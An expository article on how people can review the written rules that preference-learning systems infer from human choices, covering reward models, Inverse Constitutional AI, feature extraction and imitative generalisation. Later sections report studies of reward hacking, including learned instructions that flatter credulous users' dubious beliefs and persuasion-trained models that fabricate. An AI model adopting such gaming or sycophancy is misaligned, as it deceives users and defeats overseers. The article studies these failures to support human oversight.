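# Human review of the rules that AI systems infer from people's preferences

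## What is a learned rule, and what does it mean to audit one?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices, ratings, edits or other feedback, and acts on those inferences. Chatbots are its best-known products. Developers show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train the chatbot to give answers of that kind. Most preference-learning systems store what they have learned as numbers that people can't interpret. Some can also express it as written rules, such as "prefer the shorter answer", and list the choices behind each rule. A person can then approve, correct or reject each rule before the system acts on it, but this check is useful only if people can tell a wrong rule from a right one.

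### From choices to scores

AI systems infer learned rules from comparisons, each of which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of such feedback. Somebody asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking the latest sources. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

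A reward model turns many such comparisons into a way of scoring new answers. In the usual recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. The gap between two numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

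When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

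A score of this kind doesn't explain why an answer was preferred. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the formula's probability unchanged, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement. The score also combines qualities as different as helpfulness and honesty into a single number, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out. In the South African comparison, the preferred answer was more accurate, longer and more cautious. A reward model that favours accurate answers and one that favours long answers would both rank it first, and nobody could tell from the scores which one they had.

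### A rule and its two figures

A learned rule is a readable statement, inferred by a machine, of what makes people prefer one option to another. Its supporting evidence is the recorded choices or feedback that a reviewer sees as grounds for it. A rule usually comes with two figures, coverage and rule accuracy. Coverage is the share of comparisons in which the rule favours one of the two options. Rule accuracy is the share of those covered comparisons in which the rule picks the option that people chose. If a rule agrees with people on *a* of *N* comparisons, disagrees on *b*, and favours neither option in the rest, its coverage is (a + b)/N and its accuracy is a/(a + b).

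The names vary between fields. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, use the rule-learning term "confidence" for *a*/(*a* + *b*) and "support" for either *a* or *a*/*N*. Support is therefore lower than coverage unless the rule never errs.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose rules from a sample of comparisons. They then tested a selection of the rules on larger sets, including 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. One of the rules was "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity." Its coverage on Chatbot Arena was 97.1% and its accuracy 57.1%.

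The rule favoured one answer in about 4,970 of the 5,115 comparisons. It matched the voter in about 2,840 of those (57%) and contradicted the voter in about 2,130. Tossing a coin would match the voter about 50% of the time, so the rule does a little better than chance. The gap is unlikely to be luck, because with that many comparisons, a coin's match rate would fall within about 1.5 percentage points of 50% in 95 samples out of 100.

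The two figures leave out most of what a reviewer would want to know, including why voters chose as they did. Voters may have liked length for its own sake, or they may have liked complete answers, which tend to be longer. Findeis and colleagues state that they cannot show that the original annotators used any of the rules, and that several quite different sets of rules may fit the same data equally well. A reviewer also cannot tell from an accuracy of 57.1% where the 2,130 exceptions lie. They might be scattered at random or all be requests for a quick fact.

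It is hard to believe that nearly every pair of answers on Chatbot Arena contained one that was *overly* long, so GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that applied the rule to each comparison, probably took the phrase to mean simply "longer". A similar rule supports this reading. "Select the response that contains redundant information" covered only 12.8% of the same comparisons, and its accuracy was 39.7%, which means that voters mostly rejected the redundant answer. Voters therefore leaned towards longer answers and away from padded ones, but someone who read only the verbosity rule would conclude that they liked padding.

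### Four ways for a rule to be wrong

**Chance rules** fit the sample by luck and fail on new data from the same source. Findeis and colleagues also tested their rules on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, where "presents ambiguous or non-committal language" reached an accuracy of 100%. Its coverage was 0.2%, which is a single comparison. Another rule, "does not consider personal preferences", also scored 100%, on about three comparisons, and random guessing would get three right one time in eight. On Chatbot Arena the two rules scored 30.4% and 42.4%. The drop alone doesn't prove that the rules were lucky, because Chatbot Arena is a different source, but a single comparison is too little evidence for a rule in any case. A chance rule can sound sensible, so to catch one, a reviewer needs to know how many comparisons its score is based on and, ideally, how it does on held-out data, which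 the developers did not use for learning.

**Over-broad rules** hold where the system learned them but not everywhere the system applies them. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studies the preferences that AI assistants store in memory, describes a user who prefers to write AWS Lambda functions (small programs that run on Amazon's servers) in Python. If the assistant stores this as "prefers Python" and acts on it when the same user asks how to build a phone game, it is applying the rule beyond the evidence for it. The verbosity rule has a similar weakness. Its accuracy on PRISM as a whole was 57.7%, yet when Findeis and colleagues took 30 comparisons in which PRISM participants from one region had preferred a particular model, the rules they extracted favored *concise* answers. Thirty comparisons are few, but they raise the question of whose preference the general rule describes.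 More data from the original source will not settle such questions, because the reviewer needs to know about the people and situations that the system will meet later.

**Unwanted rules** correctly predict people's choices but should not guide the system. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A developer could confirm that rule on a million new votes and still have good reason to reject it. The reviewer has to know what the system is for and which of the voters' habits it should not copy. Reasonable people can disagree about that. Many developers would reject the verbosity rule as annotator bias, while someone who thinks voters were rewarding thoroughness might want to rewrite it. Findeis and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a rule favouring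 "a definitive stance without nuance", because the annotators may have been pushing back against chatbots that hedge too much.

**Misapplied rules** are worded correctly, but the system interprets or follows them differently from the reviewer. Findeis and colleagues found an example when they reversed all the labels in an AlpacaEval sample, so that the answer people had rejected counted as preferred. GPT-4o wrote rules for the reversed data. When it applied those rules to new comparisons, it agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time, against 27% without the rules. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, received the same rules and did no better than random choice. Because the rules were identical in both cases, a reviewer could find this error only by checking how each model applied them to concrete examples.

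A single rule can fail in several of these ways. The verbosity rule is certainly not a chance rule on Chatbot Arena, but it is arguably unwanted, and it is over-broad for people who like short answers. It is also misapplied if the model that applies it treats "overly lengthy" as "longer".

### The audit as a detection task

To audit a set of learned rules is to decide, for each one, whether the system should act on it. The auditor can be a person, an automated test, or both. The auditor can reject a wrong rule (a hit, in the language of signal detection theory), approve a wrong rule (a miss), reject a sound rule (a false alarm), or approve a sound rule. The detection rate is the share of wrong rules that the auditor rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound rules rejected.

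*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory, the psychology of telling a meaningful signal from noise, as a framework for people who check the outputs of AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a more recent framework for human oversight, treats monitoring in the same way. Both works concern oversight in general and report nothing about learned rules, so only their method of scoring a reviewer applies here. Its main benefit is that it separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell errors from non-errors, from response bias, which is how ready they are to report an error at all. A reviewer who rejects every rule has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, and so has not helped to tell bad rules from good ones.

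For this reason, an audit cannot be measured by whether the reviewers found the rules sensible. In an invented set of 100 rules, 20 are wrong, and two reviewers each approve 90.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules approved, of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong rules rejected, of 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Sound rules rejected, of 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 10% |

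Reviewer A rejected half of the wrong rules and none of the sound ones, while Reviewer B rejected wrong and sound rules at the same rate, which is no better than chance. Both could be reported as endorsing 90% of the rules, so the endorsement rate alone doesn't show which reviewer could tell wrong rules from sound ones. Asking them how plausible the rules seemed wouldn't show this either, because, as Kliegr and colleagues caution, a person who finds a rule plausible has not necessarily understood it correctly.

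To calculate either rate, someone other than the reviewer has to establish which rules are wrong, for instance by planting false rules in the list or by testing every rule on held-out data. For unwanted rules, this answer key depends on a decision about values. Langer and colleagues make this point about unfair outputs, which nobody can count before choosing a standard of fairness. The detection rate also depends on which kinds of errors the key includes. A reviewer might catch every unwanted rule but no chance rules, and a single rate averaged over both kinds would not show that difference.

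### Approving, editing and limiting a rule

An approved rule keeps its coverage and accuracy figures, but an edited rule is a new rule and needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it. For example, a reviewer might change "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" to "contains redundant information" and think of this as a minor rewording. On Chatbot Arena, that edit lowers coverage from 97.1% to 12.8% and accuracy from 57.1% to 39.7%, so a rule that voters mostly agreed with becomes one that they mostly voted against.

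A reviewer can also keep a rule's wording but limit where it applies, which is the natural remedy for a rule that is too broad. Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, study an editor for an assistant's memory that offers this choice. If the assistant has recorded that someone bought a desk for a temporary workspace, the person can bar it from using that fact in recommendations, allow it for the original task only, or allow it for any task.

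Scope settings bring back the problem of misapplied rules, because it is unclear what "only this task" covers. For example, a bookcase for a new apartment may or may not count as part of furnishing the workspace. Tonni and Shahid asked 20 people to choose a setting, showed them one use that it allowed and one that it blocked, and had them predict two further uses. Ten of the 20 got at least one prediction wrong or were unsure. The task resembles a rule audit, but the participants had chosen the rule themselves and no machine had inferred it. The study was also a small pilot with no comparison group, and its participants were the researchers' friends and classmates, who took a median of 41 seconds. Still, each participant had only one rule to consider and had chosen it, which should have made prediction easier. When asked whether the outcomes matched what they wanted, nine of the ten who predicted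 both uses correctly said yes, and none of the other ten did.

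## Why might a person's judgement add something that the data lack?

A reviewer who limits a rule to one kind of task is claiming to know where a preference stops, and the recorded choices may contain no evidence about that either way. The case for human review depends on people being able to make such claims well. It runs as follows:

1. Many rules fit the same recorded choices equally well.
2. Some of those rules give different answers in cases that the system will meet later.
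3. The recorded choices offer no grounds for picking one of these rules over another.
4. A person sometimes knows something else that does.

Findeis and colleagues concede the first point about their own rules. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly argues that two neural networks can do equally well on the training data yet compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new inputs. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) found the same problem when modelling how people learn rules. Language models fitted people's behaviour at least as well as the best Bayesian models, but the two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules people infer.

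The claim about what a person knows is the doubtful one, and most of the support for it consists of theory and invented cases.

### Twelve choices and two rules

Suppose a user compares 12 pairs of replies, all about code, and picks the shorter one each time. The rules "prefers short replies" and "prefers short replies about code" both have 100% coverage and accuracy on this sample, but the second makes no prediction about length on other topics. The difference matters if the user asks about a worrying medical result, because a system that follows the general rule could give a two-line answer.

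Bayes' rule shows what the 12 choices can and can't settle:

P(code-only | choices) / P(general | choices) = [P(code-only) / P(general)] × [P(choices | code-only) / P(choices | general)]

The odds between the two rules after seeing the choices equal the odds beforehand (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the choices are under each rule. Suppose both rules allow for mistakes and give the user a 90% chance of picking the shorter of two replies about code. The probability that the user picks the shorter reply twelve times out of twelve is then 0.9^12, about 28%, under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the choices don't change the odds between the rules. The choices are still evidence that length matters to this user. If it made no difference, their probability would be 1 in 4,096, so they favour either rule over that possibility by more than 1,100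 to 1.

Those odds have to come from the reviewer. A reviewer who has watched programmers copy a snippet and ignore the explanation might think the code-only rule is four times as likely as the general one. That reviewer ends up giving the code-only rule a probability of 80% and restricts the rule to code.

Now suppose that the reviewer is wrong and the user likes every reply short. The arithmetic is the same, so the reviewer is still 80% confident in the wrong rule. Another thousand comparisons about code wouldn't change that, but comparisons on other topics would, because there the general rule gives the shorter reply a 90% chance and the code-only rule gives it 50%. Each time the user picks the shorter reply on those topics, the odds shift towards the general rule by a factor of 1.8.

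| Reviewer's prior odds for the code-only rule | Odds after 12 comparisons about code | Short replies picked on other topics before the general rule becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 3 |
| 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 8 |

A little data can therefore correct a mistaken reviewer, provided it includes comparisons on which the rules disagree. But no amount of data will correct a reviewer who assigned the general rule zero probability. *Human-Machine Collaboration on Generative Meta-Learning* (2026) builds the same dependence on a person's beliefs into a formal model, in which a person filters machine-generated data according to what they believe about the setting where the system will operate. If those beliefs are wrong, they will keep the wrong data.

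The likelihood ratio of 1 also depends on how the examples were sampled. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) studies the number game, in which people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge which others belong. Its model of human behaviour includes a "size principle". If the examples are drawn at random from the concept itself, each is more probable under a narrower concept, and n examples of a concept with |h| members have a likelihood of (1/|h|)^n. If a quarter of the user's requests concern code, twelve examples about code would then favour the code-only rule by 4^12, or nearly 17 million, to 1.

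That conclusion would be right if the user had picked the examples to show where they like brevity. It would be badly wrong if the user had just spent the week programming, because the topics would reflect their workload rather than how widely the preference applies. The 12 choices look identical in both cases, but a reviewer may know which case is true.

Software can also break the tie, but only by using its own prior. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that imitates a task from a few demonstrations. The system instructs a language model to prefer simpler explanations, even among equally probable ones, and to keep them general. The same instruction would probably select "prefers short replies" here, the opposite of the reviewer's choice. Simplicity is a reasonable default, but it isn't based on any knowledge of programmers. A developer also can't assume that a language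 model's expectations match people's. In the number game, the fitted bias towards rule-like concepts was 1 for GPT and 0.9 for people. That gap is small, but the task has little to do with preferences.

### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed building this use of human judgement into machine learning. Barnes (2021), who had worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. Both start from the observation that a neural network also has something like a prior, which comes from its architecture and training method and can favour rules that a person would think absurd.

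Barnes's example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky stands on snow. "Lots of white pixels in the bottom half means husky" fits the photos as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". In the new photos some huskies stand on grass, and the white-pixel rule fails. The people available to label photos know what dogs are but can't name the breeds, so they can't simply do the job themselves. The method has four steps:

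1. People judge how plausible various texts of labelling instructions are. They also judge how likely a given label is for a given photo, assuming that a text is true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, because the search that follows goes through more texts than people could read.
2. A search finds the text with the highest combined score.
3. People use that text to label a sample of the new photos.
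4. Another model learns to imitate those labels and labels the remaining new photos.

The score in the search is the logarithm of the prior plus that of the likelihood:

z* = argmax_z [ log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) ]

- z is a candidate text, and z* is the one that wins.
- argmax_z means "the z that makes the expression in brackets largest".
- P(z) is the prior probability that a person gives to the text, before checking it against the data.
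- x is a case, such as a photo or a pair of replies, and y is its recorded label, such as "husky" or "the shorter one".
- P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person would give to that label after reading z.
- Σ adds up the terms for every labelled case.

This is Bayes' rule again, with logarithms turning the multiplication into addition. For the user with 12 comparisons, the sum is 12 × log 0.9, or −1.26, under both rules. The reviewer's priors of 80% and 20% add −0.22 for the code-only rule and −1.61 for the general one. The totals are −1.49 and −2.87, so the search picks the code-only rule solely because of the prior.

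The last two steps explain the name "imitative generalisation". The final model handles only photos of the kind that people have labelled for it, so people, rather than the network, generalise from snow to grass.

The husky example makes the method look a little better than it is, because one of the two rules is silly. The same is true of an example that Sanghyeon Seo gives in a comment on Barnes's post. An army of 50 has beaten an army of 5, and an army of 150 has beaten an army of 15. "The larger army wins" fits both battles, but so does "an even number of soldiers beats an odd number". Almost anyone would pick the right rule in these cases. Learned rules about preferences are harder to judge, because a language model usually writes them and they tend to sound reasonable whether or not they are right. For example, "prefers short replies" and "prefers short replies about code" are both sensible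 things to believe about someone.

### Objections and replies

Richard Ngo, another commenter, objected that people are very bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that nothing better is available than the best prior of a person with AI assistance, and that anyone who thought the network's prior was better could adopt it. This reply explains why a person should have the final say, but it doesn't show that the person will be accurate. Users who check rules about their own taste have evidence that the system never recorded. Accuracy is a greater concern when a developer checks rules drawn from thousands of strangers' votes, because the developer has much less to go on.

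Length is a more practical problem. Barnes concedes that z might take a person too long to read, that long texts are hard to search, and that some knowledge may be hard to put into words efficiently. The hope is that AI assistants could find the relevant passages, or that two AI systems could debate what the text implies while a person judges. Barnes also considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts have written labels, but someone would then have to check that the part labelled "husky" doesn't actually detect snow. A list of preference rules is far shorter than a description of everything a vision model knows about dogs, so length is less of a problem here, at least while the list stays short.

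The rules in even a short list interact. Ngo could see no way, even in theory, to assign a prior to many large claims taken together. Suppose that a reviewer is 90% sure of each of 20 rules. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.9^20, about 12%, if the rules are independent, but 90% if they are either all sound or all wrong. The reviewer should expect two wrong rules on average in both cases, but the 20 separate judgements don't determine how far to trust the list as a whole. Rules can also conflict. "Prefer the shorter reply" and "prefer the reply that explains its reasoning" are both plausible, but they will often favour different replies to a hard question.

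Barnes answers that people can compare two versions of the whole text and pick the more plausible one without calculating anything, and that a model can learn the prior from those comparisons. Barnes was unsure how big an obstacle this would be in practice. But the answer suggests that approving rules one at a time, the obvious way to run a review, leaves out a judgement the theory requires.

I find the worry about persuasion more serious, because a search for texts that people find plausible may turn up texts that are merely convincing.

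Experiments on persuasion give some reason to expect this, although they don't involve learned rules. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training language models purely on how far they shift someone's beliefs substantially increased their use of misaligned tactics, including fabrication. The reward did not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones. Guidance on strategy, a better starting point for training, and a reward that accounted for tactics improved both the models' conduct and their persuasiveness.

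The likelihood term in imitative generalisation partly protects against persuasive falsehoods, because a false rule scores badly if people who believe it mispredict the recorded choices. But human judgement was supposed to help when two rules fit the choices equally well, as in the 12 comparisons. The protection is missing in those cases, because the likelihood term cancels out and the choice between the rules depends only on plausibility.

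Ngo also asked how the proposal differs from training a system to predict correctly, having it explain itself, and penalising explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing in such a scheme forces the explanation to match the reasoning behind the predictions. In imitative generalisation, people make their predictions from a text, z, so they will predict badly if z leaves out the real reasons. Likewise, approving a learned rule does little good if the system acts on something else. Whether working systems follow their stated rules is a separate question.

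Christiano raises another objection to his own idea in *My research methodology* (2021). A system might predict its data from a description of the world in very unfamiliar terms, such as atoms. Statements connecting that description to things people care about would help a reader, but the search would drop them because they wouldn't improve the fit and every added claim lowers the prior. Christiano calls the scenario exotic but thinks something like it could happen. A more ordinary version could affect preference rules, since a caveat such as "nobody has tested this outside code" doesn't improve the fit to 12 comparisons about code.

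### The nearest experiment

Barnes described imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The most similar experiment is in Biddulph and colleagues' *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), which stores what a system learns as written instructions. One language model performs a task under the instructions, while another reads the results and their rewards and proposes better instructions. The process repeats, keeping the instructions that lead to the highest rewards. A commenter on the post about the paper said the method strongly resembled imitative generalisation, and knew of no empirical work on imitative generalisation itself.

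Biddulph and colleagues tried this in three settings where they deliberately made the reward easy to exploit. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with users' dubious beliefs, but only if their history showed that they trusted AI uncritically. The resulting instructions were to classify users as skeptics or believers, then debunk the skeptics' beliefs and validate the believers'. Across the three settings, instructions that caused frequent cheating described the cheating in a significant majority of cases. Models that learned to cheat through ordinary training mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the offending instructions generally reduced cheating and improved performance on the real goal.

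This supports the idea that a readable format can expose an unwanted rule, but it doesn't test the human prior. The search maximised reward alone, without considering what people find plausible, and a language model deleted the cheating instructions. Biddulph and colleagues think a person could do this, since each run produces only one set of instructions. The case against the cheating instructions also didn't depend on prior odds. They correctly described what the reward favoured, and the objection was that no one should want a chatbot to behave that way.

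Writing everything down also had drawbacks. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary training, possibly because some strategies are hard to put into words. Deletion was also sometimes incomplete. In the setting with dubious beliefs, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" reads like a note about style, but it tended to make the model endorse those beliefs with pseudoscience.

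## How are preferences turned into rules that people can read?

The prompt-optimisation experiment produced readable instructions because the instructions were the only part of the system that could change. Most preference-learning systems instead produce a set of recorded choices or a trained reward model, and someone then has to extract rules from these. Two methods do this in opposite orders. Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model propose rules, then counts how often each one matches people's choices. What's In My Human Feedback? first finds numerical patterns in the answers, then has a language model describe them in words.

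The evidence in this section is about the learned rules themselves, but it comes from tests of software. It shows what a reviewer would see, but almost nothing about how well people review it.

### Guess first, then count

In this field, a constitution is a short list of written principles that a language model follows when it judges answers. Inverse Constitutional AI works backwards from the judgements to the list. Findeis and colleagues define its goal as

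c* = argmax_c agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

- c is a list of rules, n is the most it may contain, and c* is the best list.
- p_o stands for the recorded choices.
- M is a language model, and p_M(c) stands for the choices it makes when it follows the list.
- agreement is the share of comparisons on which the two sets of choices match.

Because the formula includes M, the best list is specific to that model. A list containing "overly lengthy" can still score well if M treats the phrase as meaning "longer".

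Nobody can try every possible list, so the algorithm takes five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees one comparison with the preferred answer marked, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. It does this under two different prompts, one of which asks for bad traits, because a single prompt gave too narrow a range of rules.
2. **Cluster.** Software turns each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and groups rules with similar embeddings.
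3. **Sample.** The algorithm picks one rule at random from each group.
4. **Test.** For every comparison, a language model decides whether each remaining rule favours the first answer, the second or neither. This gives the counts *a* (agreements with people) and *b* (disagreements).
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops rules that don't help and, by default, rules with coverage below 10%. It ranks the others by *a* − *b* and keeps the top n, usually five.

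Without the last two steps, performance fell on every dataset where Findeis and colleagues tried it.

Ranking by *a* − *b* favours broad rules. On the 5,115 Chatbot Arena comparisons, the verbosity rule scores about 700 because its small edge applies to almost all of them. A rule favouring numbered lists, with an accuracy of 62.3% and coverage of 45.5%, scores about 570. A hypothetical rule that was right 90% of the time but covered only 12% of comparisons would score about 490 and rank below both. A reviewer who sees only the top five may therefore miss the rule that best predicts people's choices in a particular situation. The ranking also scores each rule separately, although the formula applies to the whole list.

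Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on choices they had made up from known rules. One set of 30 comparisons followed three arbitrary preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 37.8% of these choices without a constitution and 86.7% with one. Lists of three rules reached 75%, even though three rules had produced the data, probably because the three rules on a list seldom matched all three original ones. The algorithm wrote and tested its rules on the same 30 comparisons, so the experiment checks whether it can recover a known rule but doesn't address rules that fit the data by chance.

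Real choices are a harder test. Findeis and colleagues used the algorithm to write rules from 65 AlpacaEval comparisons, then tested the rules on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 72.6% of the time without the rules and 68.5% with them. The small drop may mean that GPT-4o focused on the short list of rules and neglected things it would otherwise have considered. The 72.6% matters more to a reviewer, because a model that already tends to choose what people choose will do so under almost any harmless list of rules. The 68.5% is therefore very weak evidence that the rules are right.

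Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, compared rules extracted by Inverse Constitutional AI with a list of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. On 500 held-out comparisons from a dataset about harmless answers, the extracted rules reproduced 60.65% of the choices and the irrelevant rules reproduced 56.6%, a difference of about four percentage points. The difference was much larger on a second dataset, which included only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. There the extracted rules reproduced 71.2% of the choices, and the irrelevant rules about 47%. The method seems to work best when one answer is clearly better, but those are the choices a developer least needs help understanding.

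Henneking and Beger also noticed that many rules were too closely tied to the comparison they came from, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). The later steps never reword a rule, so a poor one is either kept as written or dropped. In their revised version, the prompt calls for more general rules, and the rule nearest the centre of each group is chosen. A second revision groups similar comparisons before any rules are written. It raised agreement on the clear-cut dataset to 76.2% but made practically no difference on the harmlessness data (60.75%). Prompting for general rules may also produce over-broad ones like "prefers Python".

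There is even less evidence for rules about individuals. Findeis and colleagues wrote three-rule constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, one with 12 recorded votes and the other with 9. On average, GPT-4o reproduced about one more of the first user's votes with the rules than without them, and half a vote more of the second user's. There were too few votes to hold any back for testing.

### Find a pattern first, then name it

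The method of Movva and colleagues starts by subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's. This leaves 1,536 numbers that represent how the two answers differ, but no person can read them. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, compresses these numbers into a code and then rebuilds them from that code. "Sparse" means that most entries in the code are zero for any given input. Here the code has 32 entries, or features, and about four are active in a typical comparison. To rebuild the input from so few numbers, the network has to use each feature for a difference that keeps recurring, such as the use of emojis. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of the trait and negative if the second does.

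The steps so far don't use information about which answer people preferred. The features show what the dataset could reveal about preferences. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, for example, people's votes contain no information about politeness, and no method can extract a rule about it. What a dataset could reveal varies even when annotators receive the same instruction. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, were both told to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged at all, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether they raised environmental issues.

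Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the difference. A separate check removes descriptions that don't match their features. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset have a description that passes this check.

The recorded choices come in only at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

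- σ is the curve that also turns a gap between reward scores into a probability.
- z is the value of the feature, and ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers.
- α is a constant, and γ measures the effect of length.
- β measures the effect of the feature after allowing for length.

On LMArena, answers that refuse a request have a win rate 31 percentage points lower than answers of the same length that don't. Headings, lists and bold type raise the win rate by 19 points. Correcting for length is an advantage over simple counts. For example, when Inverse Constitutional AI finds that voters like numbered lists, that may be partly because answers with lists are longer.

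Movva and colleagues compared their own method with an older one, Inverse Constitutional AI, using the ten strongest features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their method, 43 predicted people's choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues note that the two methods find different things and could complement each other. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to produce broad principles, such as answering the question directly.

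There is also some evidence that the features correspond to reasons people would give. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the comparison being explained, versus 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The judge may have been lenient or the explanations vague, since so many matched inactive features, but the gap is still large.

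### What the missing third means for a reviewer

Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predict choices using the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a model gives the first answer a higher chance of being preferred in a comparison where people chose it than in one where they chose the second answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The features averaged 0.672, while a black-box reward model trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.766. The features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is impressive for such a short list.

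The remaining third is a problem for anyone who has to approve the list. Even if a reviewer reads every description and finds them all acceptable, an ordinary reward model that the developer then trains on the data can learn from whatever the features missed. The reviewer doesn't know what that is, and it could be harmless detail about which explanations are clearer or an unwanted rule.

The features kept 84% of the improvement that the full embeddings gave, which implies an AUC of roughly 0.70 for the embeddings. Most of the gap therefore arose before the autoencoder was applied, and adding features would not recover that part. Movva and colleagues also doubt that embeddings capture whether an answer is correct, and they removed questions with objectively right answers, such as maths and coding problems, where correctness might decide the vote. A list without "prefer correct answers" therefore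 doesn't show that people didn't care about correctness.

Even 0.672 probably overstates what a person can check, because the prediction appears to use all 32 features, including the 12 or so that have no reliable description.

A developer could close the gap by using the features as the reward model, so that nothing outside the list affected the score, but the predictions would be worse. In the pairs of comparisons that define the AUC, the features get the order wrong about 33% of the time and the black-box model about 23%. Whether the review justifies the extra errors depends on how many wrong rules people catch.

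### Building the rules into the system

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, make rules part of the training reward. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, explains why one answer in a pair is better. The same model extracts rules from that explanation and then merges the rules from all the examples, which typically reduces them to 1–2% of their original number. During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, checks each new answer against each rule and returns a 1 or a 0. The reward for an answer is

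reward = 10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5 + reward model's score − drift penalty

The drift penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point. If there were 20 rules, satisfying one more would add half a point.

With length controlled for, the resulting chatbot's answers beat GPT-4's 21.6% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the best chatbot trained without rules. The rules for this test came from 256 examples in UltraFeedback. Language models generated the preferences in that dataset, so a person reviewing the rules would be checking one AI system's account of another's preferences.

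Other designs make the reward model readable by restricting its form. A concept-bottleneck reward model first scores an answer on named qualities, such as clarity, and then calculates the final score from those scores alone. Findeis and colleagues describe a similar model by Go and colleagues, which rates 13 fixed features and uses regression to weight them. A tree-structured reward function scores an option using a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through the tree can be read as a rule that assigns a score. In both designs the reviewer sees the real calculation, but a label can still be misleading, since a feature called "honesty" may actually measure how confident an answer sounds.

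Assistants with memory often have the least evidence for the rules they infer. After a user corrects one piece of code, the assistant may store a general preference, as with the programmer whose use of Python for one kind of task became "prefers Python". Inverse Constitutional AI also writes each rule from a single comparison, but it then tests the rule on all the others. An assistant with only one correction has nothing to test the rule on, so any coverage or accuracy figure would be meaningless. Judging the rule then depends almost entirely on the user's own knowledge.

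### What approving a rule changes

The effect of reviewing a rule depends on how the rule relates to the system. A rule can describe the recorded choices, describe how a trained model behaves, or be an instruction the system executes.

When a rule describes the data, approving or rejecting it has no effect unless someone then changes the data or the training. Movva and colleagues changed the data to counter the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. They found the comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities.

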